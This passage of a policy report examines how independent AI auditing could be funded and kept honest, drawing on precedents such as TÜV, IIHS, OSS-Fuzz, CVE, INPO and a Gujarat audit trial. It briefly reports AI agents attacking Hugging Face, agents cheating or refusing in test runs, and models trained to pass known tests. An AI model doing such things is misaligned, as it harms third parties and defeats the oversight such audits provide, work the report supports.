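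The database could prevent such mistakes if contributors filled in the details, which they often don't have. Every record names the model, but the service or software that ran it is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of results. Even when all 31 source formats count equally, on average only 27% of results include this information. Only 23% include the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

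Missing details matter most when two results disagree. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 of Stanford's HELM tests on three models and compared individual answers with the official records. On one test, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. On another, the same recipe had selected different questions, so the scores weren't comparable. The shared format made it possible to see these problems, but not always to find their causes.

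Disagreements like this are common. Reuel, Chim and colleagues found that when several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. They also found that 96.5% of all results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. When developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, outsiders had provided 16.6% of those settings and developers had provided none.

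An auditor shouldn't rely on an old score if the model or its safeguards have changed since the test, or if the questions have leaked. A score from the developer needs an independent check, because the developer may have published only its best attempt. The database's automatic checks only confirm that a record has the right fields and format, so an invented score could pass. Records that include every answer are safer to reuse, since an auditor can read a sample and see whether an agent cheated, refused or ran into broken software.

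An auditor looking for rare behaviour could also combine ten shared results, each from a single run, but only if the testers used the same version of the model and similar settings.

### Could a hosting platform test every upload?

A platform that hosts open models has an advantage over most auditors because it already holds the model files and could examine their internals without asking for access. It could also run the same test on every upload and show the result where people choose what to download. Hugging Face currently lets benchmark creators show results on its leaderboards and model pages, which makes existing results easier to find but doesn't audit the models.

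Testing every model thoroughly would be far too expensive. Running the $70,000 tool from the worked example on all 22,235 models in Every Eval Ever would cost about $1.6 billion, while a short automatic test at $10 a model would cost about $220,000. A platform could give every upload the short test and save longer ones for models that many people download or that look suspicious. Researchers have used a similar method to rank models on HELM, starting with short tests and testing only the top candidates more thoroughly.

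An uploader who knew the questions in the cheap test could train the model to pass, and anyone can modify an open model after downloading it. A green tick on the model's page might then give people more confidence than a $10 test justifies. The platform would also need to decide what to do when a model fails. It has a commercial reason to host as many models as possible, and removing one that turned out to be harmless would annoy users.

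Closed models are a bigger problem. The most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't be downloaded from such platforms, so even a perfect scheme would miss them. Platforms are better placed to screen the thousands of small models that no auditor would otherwise look at.

### Who still can't evaluate independently?

Free tools and shared results don't give everyone the means to run an audit. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government institutes in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026). For each, they asked who chose what to test and who controlled the computing, data, money and access to models.

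Kenya's institute took part in two of the joint tests. In the first, it labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the second, it also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought local concerns into the test. But there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models, and the institutes leading the exercise supplied the scoring system. Its automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice the mistakes had little control over the scoring system.

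National wealth doesn't fully explain this, since Canada, a rich country, also has no documented role in running models in these exercises. The records don't show whether either country wanted to run them, and a sensible division of labour could leave much the same records. Adan and colleagues worry about whether a country could carry on alone if the leading institutes lost interest or disagreed about what counts as harmful.

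Among the African projects, teams that designed their own tests but relied on outside computing had at most partial independence. Several used free credits from AI or cloud companies, which expire and may be hard to renew. The IrokoBench benchmark relied on five short-term sources. The link between outside computing and limited independence follows partly from the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical analysis.

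Only two projects were highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda paid for its computing with a foundation grant, and a South African team used its university's hardware, some rented computers and volunteers. Sunbird's main experiment took about 20 hours on a powerful chip, which would cost roughly $50 at $2.50 an hour. Another study, led from Spain with scans from hospitals in five African countries, ran on a single consumer graphics card.

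Computing was therefore not always the main obstacle. Tests of frontier agents cost far more, but a small grant can cover a modest test in a local language. Paying a permanent team to repeat that test on each new model is harder, because most grants end with the project. Adan and colleagues recommend several years of funding, dedicated computing and a real say in what to test. A free copy of Inspect would save such a team months of engineering, but it would still need salaries and access to the models.

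## How have other industries paid for shared safety infrastructure?

Even when a tool is free to use, someone has to pay the people who work on it. Other industries faced this problem long before AI developers did. Factory owners, car insurers, software companies, a government agency and nuclear operators have all paid for safety work that others could use, though for quite different reasons.

### Boiler owners in Mannheim

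A steam boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in January 1865, killing one man and injuring four people. *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* (2015) attributes the accident to a shortage of water, excessive pressure and poor maintenance. A qualified technician could have spotted the problem, but regular inspections were not yet common. A year later, more than 20 local entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, according to Tech Policy Press.

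They copied the idea from factory owners in England, who had founded what TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine* calls the world's first technical inspection association. The main expense was finding and keeping engineers who understood boilers. A brewery with one or two boilers couldn't keep such an engineer busy, but an association could, and each extra inspection then cost little more than a visit. This was closer to sharing a team of auditors who examine each model by hand than to sharing a reusable tool, although the engineers could apply what they learned from one boiler to the next.

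The owners had good reason to pay, because an explosion could wreck their own factories and kill their workers. The association also sold insurance, so its members presumably shared the bill when an inspector missed something. Its first inspector, Carl Isambert, reported that some owners awaited him "like a sick person awaits a doctor", according to Meile der Innovationen, a German website about innovation.

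Boiler explosions became much rarer, and boiler owners in Hamburg, Magdeburg and Munich soon founded associations of their own. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* credits the Mannheim association's success with ending state inspections. The associations grew into the TÜV companies, which now check products ranging from cars to medical devices. TÜV Rheinland goes back to an association that boiler owners founded in 1872.

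The worst failures came after the TÜV companies had moved into work where mistakes mainly hurt people other than the client. A boiler owner who might die in an explosion wants the inspector to find faults, but a company that needs a certificate may prefer an inspector who misses them. In 2018 TÜV Süd's Brazilian subsidiary certified a mining company's dam as stable, and a few months later the dam collapsed and killed about 270 people. DW also mentions press reports about a hip replacement that TÜV Süd certified for an Austrian manufacturer.

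### Car insurers and crash tests

In 1959, three associations representing more than 500 American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They covered 80% of the market, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. The institute opened its own test centre in 1992 and finished a $30 million expansion in 2015. US and Canadian car insurers still provide all of its funding, its president told a congressional committee (Harkey, 2025).

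The costly parts are the test centre and the research into which crashes to simulate. The ratings cost almost nothing to reuse, because anyone can look them up before buying a car. The institute also avoids some tests by applying one rating to all models with the same structure and by accepting some manufacturers' test data after checking it.

Insurers pay for injuries and damage when their customers crash, so safer cars reduce their costs. Most of the market contributes, so few competitors could benefit for free. Members also get what Olson would call selective incentives, such as reports on bumper damage that help them check suspicious claims, and the chance to hold company events at the test centre and watch a crash test.

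The institute's own researchers have tried to work out what this money achieved. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, began with the death rate per registered vehicle. For each test, they calculated

E = 1 − R_good / R_other

where R_good is the death rate in cars that got the top rating, "good", and R_other is the rate in the other rated cars. The number of lives saved in a year is then

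L = D × E × (G_t − G₀) / (1 − E × G_t)

where D is the number of deaths that year, G_t is the share of rated cars with a good rating, and G₀ is that share when the test began. For people wearing seat belts in side crashes, E was 0.47. If the share of good cars had risen from 20% to 90% and 1,000 belted people had died, L would be 570, meaning that about 1,570 would have died without the improvement.

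Across all the tests, Schumacher and colleagues estimate that better ratings saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. Using the US government's values for preventing a death, they put the benefit at $538 billion, nearly 900 times the $600 million insurers have contributed.

That ratio is too favorable because it leaves out what carmakers spent on building stronger cars, and the method doesn't adjust for drivers' ages or vehicle weight. Government tests and rules also made cars safer during the same years, although the researchers tried to allow for this. Even if the ratings deserve credit for only 1% of those lives, insurers would have paid $1.2 million for each, less than half the lowest value the government placed on a life in that period.

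Most of the benefit went to people who would otherwise have died and to their families. Insurers' savings must have been far smaller than $538 billion, but they were evidently large enough that insurers kept paying.

Carmakers also learned to pass the tests. About half of vehicles got one of the two lowest ratings in the first test in 1995, but virtually all have been rated good since the 2013 model year. The institute studied how people were still dying in highly rated cars and, in 2012, added a frontal crash test that strikes a smaller part of the car. After carmakers had spent several years improving the driver's side, it began testing the passenger's side too.

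In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety dropped its roof test, which virtually every car passed by then. The test had lasted 13 years, much longer than many AI benchmarks, which are saturated within two years.

### OpenSSL and OSS-Fuzz

OpenSSL is software that encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites. It takes rare skill to write well but is free to copy. Before 2014, the companies that relied on it gave the project very little. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, and one person worked on the code full time. The project earned more from consulting, but those customers paid for features they needed, and nobody paid for a careful review of the old code.

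In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The flaw had been in released versions for two years. Within weeks, about a dozen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund at the Linux Foundation. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, among other things. Each company's minimum commitment of $300,000 is about the cost of auditing one model by hand in the worked example.

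The companies could have afforded this long before Heartbleed, but none had to pay, and each could hope the others would. The fund didn't solve the wider problem. In 2021 a severe flaw turned up in Log4j, another program used almost everywhere and maintained by a handful of volunteers.

Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free testing service for open-source projects, in late 2016. Fuzzing means feeding a program enormous numbers of unexpected inputs to see whether any make it crash. Google covers the fixed cost, having built the system and paying for the computers. Each project needs a fuzz target, a short program that connects its code to the system, and writing one is the adaptation cost. Google also offered projects rewards to encourage them to join.

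Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported that OSS-Fuzz had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects after five months. According to Google, the service had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects by May 2025. Owners of closed software can't use the service, but they can run the underlying tools on their own machines.

Google is in a similar position to the developer with 16 models, which gains enough from a tool to build it alone. Google depends on a great deal of open-source software, so it benefits from the repairs even though its competitors do too. The service is vulnerable because it relies on one company's continued interest.

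AI has made the adaptation cheaper and the testing better. The Hacker News (2024) reports that Google began using language models to write fuzz targets in 2023, and that these targets have extended testing to more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. One of these targets exposed a flaw that had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades. Google said the existing human-written targets could not have found it.

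OSS-Fuzz still misses some flaws. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how one of the company's security researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux computers, even though OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for a long time. The researcher concludes that fuzzing needs active human oversight. AI auditing tools need it too.

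### The CVE catalogue

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, or CVE, has given each publicly known software flaw its own number since 1999. Heartbleed, for instance, is CVE-2014-0160. The number lets a software company, a government and a hospital's IT department be sure they are talking about the same flaw. The numbers are free to use, but running the catalogue takes staff, software and agreement on common rules.

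MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the CVE programme under a contract with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. More than 530 software companies, research groups and national agencies share the work by assigning CVE numbers in their own areas. But the US government has always been the only funder, according to *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025).

On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day and that it would then stop adding new flaws to its vulnerability database. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) found a federal record of an award of about $40 million the year before. Within hours, CISA extended the contract by 11 months. A CISA official, Hartman, later said the problem had been contract administration, not a shortage of money. Even so, users had only a day's notice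 that updates to the database depended on the renewal of one contract.

In September 2025, CISA called the CVE programme a "critical public good" and noted requests to consider other funding sources, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA weighs ‘alternative funding sources’ to preserve cyber vulnerability-tracking project* (2025). CISA remained the programme's only funder. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. CVE used to compete for CISA's leftover money but now reportedly has a protected place in the agency's budget.

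Even the CVE Board, which advises the programme, hasn't been shown the terms of the contract. Its minutes (CVE Board, 2026) record that a member again asked to see the contract and that MITRE's staff said they couldn't provide it. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the money is well spent or how long it will last.

A proposal to write the CVE programme into law failed to reach a vote in the House of Representatives in July 2026. CISA was ambivalent because legal recognition might protect the programme but detailed rules could make it slow to adapt, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Meanwhile, the number of flaws is growing quickly. CISA published a plan to improve the records in September, but experts were sceptical, partly because the agency hadn't released figures on the records' current quality (Starks,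 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

The scare also encouraged alternatives. CyberScoop lists a European database, a numbering system from Luxembourg and a US foundation set up to support CVE. A backup is sensible, but a catalogue is useful largely because everyone uses the same one. If one flaw had three numbers, defenders would waste time working out whether they had one problem or three. The European database avoids this by using CVE's numbers.

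Leiserson and colleagues propose a similar division for the whole system. Several governments, charities and companies would pay for a global catalogue of numbers and basic records, and each country or region would pay for any further services it wanted. Keeping the shared part small should make it easier to fund. Charging software companies for every entry would also raise money, but it would penalise those that report their own flaws.

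### Nuclear operators and INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Every operator belongs to it and pays dues. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other members' plants. It also circulates reports of faults, so when a valve fails at one plant, every other plant that uses it can check its own. Developing the standards and the staff costs much more than passing on a warning.

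Nuclear plant operators pay for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because an accident at one plant threatens them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, even a careful company could lose public support or face new rules because another company was careless.

If a nuclear accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, the law requires every other operator to contribute, with a maximum of more than $100 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer also requires membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Free-riding is hard because a company that left INPO would lose its insurance.

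But peer pressure has limits. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the company's directors, and senior executives left. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which may make staff more candid but prevents the public from checking its work.

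### How the cases compare

| | Costly to build | Cheap to reuse | Who paid | Why they paid | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler associations and TÜV | Expert inspectors | Their experience, on the next boiler | Boiler owners, later clients | Explosions destroyed their own property | Certificates for clients whose failures hurt others |
| IIHS | Test centre and research | Published ratings | Car insurers | Fewer and smaller claims | Carmakers learned to pass the tests |
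| OpenSSL | Secure code | Copies of the code | Almost nobody, then technology companies | Heartbleed | Money came only after the damage |
| OSS-Fuzz | Testing system and computers | Tests of each new version of the code | Google | It uses the software itself | Flaws survived for years in tested projects |
| CVE | Common rules and a database | Numbers for flaws | US government | National security and public benefit | Nearly stopped when one contract ran out |
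| INPO | Standards and expert staff | Warnings and lessons | Nuclear operators | One accident hurts them all | Criticism was easy to ignore without a regulator |

Boiler inspection, the OpenSSL fund and INPO each began after a disaster. Car insurers paid for shared safety work without one, because crashes happen every day and insurers can see what each costs them.

### When should a public body do the auditing?

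Governments can audit an industry themselves or oversee private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how they choose by comparing nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

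An audit involves developing a method, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. For aircraft, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. There are far too many radio devices for a government to test each one, and a faulty one usually does limited harm.

Stein and colleagues ranked the regimes by how critical the audits were. An audit is more critical if failures could seriously harm outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if checking a company's claims is expensive, or if the evidence is sensitive. Public bodies did more of the auditing where audits were more critical, and also where a few companies dominated the market.

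For AI, they therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive tests, such as those in which testers use access to a model's internals to try to draw out dangerous abilities. Private auditors, under public oversight, could run tests through ordinary conversation with the model and review a developer's security and management. Large jurisdictions such as the US and the EU might each need hundreds of staff. The UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, may be partway to that number.

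The recommendations may seem better supported than they are. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of so many factors, and some of the measures are crude, such as the length of technical standards as an estimate of how well people understand a risk. Stein and colleagues also describe who does the auditing now without measuring whether it works, so if governments often made the wrong choice, the comparison would reproduce their mistakes.

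A private institute can crash-test a car without the manufacturer's permission because anyone can buy one. Auditors can do much the same with a public chatbot, but they can't examine an unreleased model or its internals unless the developer agrees or a government requires it.

Public and private work can also be combined. When the US government updated its rule on roof strength, a roof that only just met the new minimum would earn a low "marginal" rating from IIHS, so the ratings still rewarded carmakers for exceeding the minimum. The federal regulator likewise backed INPO.

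### Which of these arrangements would work for AI?

The small number of frontier developers should make a deal easier. In Mannheim, about 20 owners were enough to start an association, and each could see who had joined. Economists measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Five developers with equal shares would score 2,000, compared with the 1,500 that Stein and colleagues count as high for nuclear power.

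The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is funded by several hundred insurers, so losing any one of them would barely affect its budget. A shared fund for AI auditing tools with five equal contributors would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

Competition is a bigger obstacle for an AI version of INPO than it was for the original. Most American nuclear operators in 1979 were regulated utilities with their own regions, so they lost little by letting an engineer from another utility inspect their plants. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's systems would learn things that could help OpenAI win customers. An AI institute would probably need permanent inspectors who don't work for any developer.

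The crash-test model suits fast-changing products least because it relies on keeping the same test for years. A test that costs $2 million to develop costs about $154,000 a year if it lasts 13 years, as the roof test did, and $2 million a year if it lasts one. OSS-Fuzz works better for them because it keeps generating new inputs and runs them on each new version of the code, and a CVE number never goes out of date.

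AI has no agreed standard for what counts as safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety chose its own standard without the carmakers' agreement and later checked it against deaths in real crashes. AI auditors can choose their own standards too, but they have nothing like the US government's record of every fatal crash to check them against.

CVE mostly avoids arguments about severity, because a flaw gets a number whether or not it is dangerous. "Not all vulnerabilities matter at the same level", Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said at a security conference in August 2026, according to Government Executive. Auditors could start a catalogue of AI faults in the same way, by recording which model did what and leaving severity for later. They would still need a rule for when two odd answers count as the same fault, which is much harder to decide for a language model than for a line of code.

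Car insurers' financial motive for funding safety tests doesn't yet carry over to AI. A car insurer can use millions of past claims to calculate what a safer car is worth. Insurers have few comparable records for AI, and Tech Policy Press notes that its risks can be systemic and global, while the risks of driving are more local. A single faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Until insurers can estimate such losses, they have no obvious way to calculate how much a better test would save them.

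OSS-Fuzz and CVE are the best precedents for AI auditing. As with OSS-Fuzz, a large developer or a government can pay for testing software that others use, which already happens with Inspect. A shared catalogue like CVE needs neither a stable product nor a price for the risk. Both arrangements would be safer with several funders. The IIHS model is the most attractive in principle, because its funders want to find faults and don't make the product, but it will have to wait until insurers or others with money at stake can measure the losses.

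Whether the INPO model works depends on how bad the failure is. If a developer's chatbot invents a refund policy, its rivals may gain customers, so they have little reason to help prevent such failures. If a model helped somebody kill thousands of people, governments might restrict every developer's models, including those of careful developers. Developers therefore have the strongest shared interest in tests for rare and severe failures, and ordinary customers are least likely to buy those tests. The boiler owners' motive is weaker for these failures because most of the victims would be outsiders.

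Nuclear operators acted only after an accident had made the danger obvious. Their regulator could close plants, and their insurer required membership in the institute. Without similar pressure, an AI developer could leave such an institute after a bad rating.

An industry that copies INPO, the nuclear power industry's safety institute, can end up with a weaker version, as the oil industry did. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission urged oil companies to create a similar institute and keep it separate from their lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute. The industry instead set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the lobby group.

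## Can developers pay for audits without controlling them?

If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, it can replace one that reports serious faults with a more lenient one the next year. The auditor knows this and, even without a bribe, may narrow a question, accept a weak explanation or soften a sentence in the summary.

A simple calculation shows what it takes to keep an auditor honest. Let V be the profit an auditor expects to lose by reporting a fault, p the chance that somebody discovers a fault it has hidden, and L what the discovery would cost it. Honesty pays if

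pL > V

Suppose an auditor makes $50,000 a year in profit from a developer and could keep the contract for another five years by staying quiet. V is then $250,000. If somebody rechecks one audit in five and always finds what the auditor hid, L has to exceed $1.25 million to deter the auditor from staying quiet. If the chance of discovery is one in a hundred, L has to exceed $25 million, almost twice METR's reported revenue for 2025. A payment scheme can make auditors more honest by lowering V or by raising p or L.

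### Enron's auditor and the credit-rating agencies

Arthur Andersen, one of the largest American accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues, so Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design. Its internal incentives also favoured keeping clients satisfied. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and the scandal destroyed the firm. The loss from being caught, L, was about as large as it could be, which suggests that the people in charge of the account thought the probability of being caught, p, was small.

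In 2002 the Sarbanes–Oxley Act put auditors of public companies under a new oversight board, which can investigate and fine them. It also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted the law to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The board's inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about box-ticking that could miss larger problems.

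Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of the effect. One examined a single agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt and found that the team monitoring old ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with business. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

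These studies show that ratings vary with who pays, but the agencies and teams may also have differed in other ways. A randomised trial gives better evidence because it assigns the systems at random.

### A randomised trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator. The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports.

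The safeguards did not work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably making up at least part of their data.

In 2009, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in an experiment with 473 factories. They left 240 under the old rules. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit.

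In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees. In the formula, random assignment and pooled pay reduced V, the re-checks raised p, and paying for accuracy raised L.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings showed a factory meeting the pollution standard when the re-check showed it didn't. Many of these false readings were just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false passes by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

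The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings that met the standard hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

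The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the incentive helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop a factory from secretly paying for a good report, and random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to cover the cost of the measurements.

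In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms across the state. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed price. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, has suggested a similar rule for AI: "auditees can pay but not select".

### What would be different for AI

Re-checks were easy in Gujarat because two people can measure the same chimney in the same way. Repeating a hand audit of an AI model is much more expensive. If each audit costs $300,000, repeating one in five would add an average of $60,000 per audit. With a reusable tool that costs $50,000 to run, the same rate of repeats would add only $10,000. Reusable tools therefore make it cheaper to catch a dishonest auditor, though a rerun wouldn't reveal that the auditor had avoided an awkward question.

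Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity. Honest reports would have had less effect if nobody had acted on them. The trial had 34 audit firms in its second year, but the Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can rigorously assess frontier AI. Assigning auditors at random wouldn't offer much protection if only three could test for deception.

Developers can control an audit without paying for it, because they also control access. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it and OpenAI agreed on the scope of its investigation into the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to MINT Research, the scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training, which may be the most important question for preventing a repeat. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed what the agents did, but they didn't examine the training run.

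Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem more generally. Evaluators need developers' goodwill to get access to the next model, so they may hesitate to publish something damaging even if they have no contract to lose. In the formula, V includes future access as well as future fees, and paying auditors from an independent source removes only the fees.

### The rules in December 2026

On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to check their safety controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post,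 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, as Enron did. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave this gap. It also favours auditors that charge, since a company can't hire METR in the ordinary sense.

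Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. From January 1, 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with the law and publish a summary. If five developers qualified, there would be five audits a year, while the tool in the worked example has to be used on seven models a year to pay for itself. But each audit could cover several of a developer's models, so the law might create enough demand.

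The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign it to get independent external evaluations, as long as they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta had not signed as of January 2026.

Several American proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has created an optional pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company defend itself in court.

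| Rule or proposal | Status | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, with a hiring deadline of December 31, 2026 | Developer | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Developer | Developer, unless the evaluator works for free |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer |
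| Connecticut pilot | Law, but optional for developers | Developer, from approved IVOs | Developer |

Virginia is studying whether to license IVOs. California will keep a register of AI auditors and bar unregistered auditors from working, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Accounts of another California bill, SB 813, conflict. The Transparency Coalition lists it as enacted, in a version that sets up working groups on standards for IVOs. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed and would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits.

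Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who should choose the auditor. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic has proposed pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI would let each developer hire its own auditor. In every arrangement in the table, the developer hires the auditor, as OpenAI proposes, although some also require the auditor to have a licence. The Gujarat trial suggests that a licence is a weak safeguard, because all the auditors who reported false passes there had one.

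### A pooled fund

Tech Policy Press published a plan in 2025 for developers to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. Assessors would have to move to a different developer after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. Spending has since grown, and in early 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected capital spending of about $180 billion for the year and Meta about $125 billion. If all of it counted as spending on general-purpose AI, Alphabet would pay $90 million and Meta about $63 million. Together, those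 two contributions would be eleven times METR's reported revenue for 2025.

The formula is based on capital spending, which doesn't include rent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other companies, so they could pay much lower fees than Google for training similar models. Charging a percentage of all spending on AI computing, whether owned or rented, would be fairer.

A bigger worry is that developers could still control the fund by threatening to stop paying. An auditor would no longer fear losing a client, but the fund's managers might avoid auditors that their largest contributor disliked so as to keep its money. The plan also suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the initial funding.

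Contributors could commit several years' money in advance, under rules that give them no say over individual audits. They could then punish the fund only when their commitment expired, by refusing to renew it. A compulsory levy would remove even that threat. A voluntary fund could start sooner, but it would be wise to limit developers to a minority of its board seats.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

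The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from participating developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Of the four schemes, this one is the most like Gujarat's system. A developer would help pay for auditing but couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work.

Participation would be optional, however, so developers that expected bad findings could stay out, and these might be the ones that most need a strict auditor. Factories in the Gujarat trial were required to have audits, yet about 30% of them failed to submit one in a given year.

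Supporters of the clearinghouse could reply that a developer would lose business by staying out of it. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of some government contracts, and a government could also insist that the clearinghouse assign the auditor. Large customers and insurers could do the same. Whether this would be enough depends on how much a developer earns from such buyers. Alternatively, a law could require all developers to take part.

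The Federation of American Scientists also worries about political influence, because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. This is partly why it wants private auditors to do the work under public oversight. But officials who controlled the assignments could still send a lenient auditor to a company they favoured. A random draw under published rules would make this harder. In Gujarat, the software assigns auditors to factories without input from regulators or auditors.

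### Licensed private verifiers

Under the IVO model, a government decides what counts as safe and licenses competing private organisations to check whether developers meet the standard. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned a version of it into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it and that fixed rules quickly become outdated. They say private verifiers could update their methods faster and competition would encourage them to improve.

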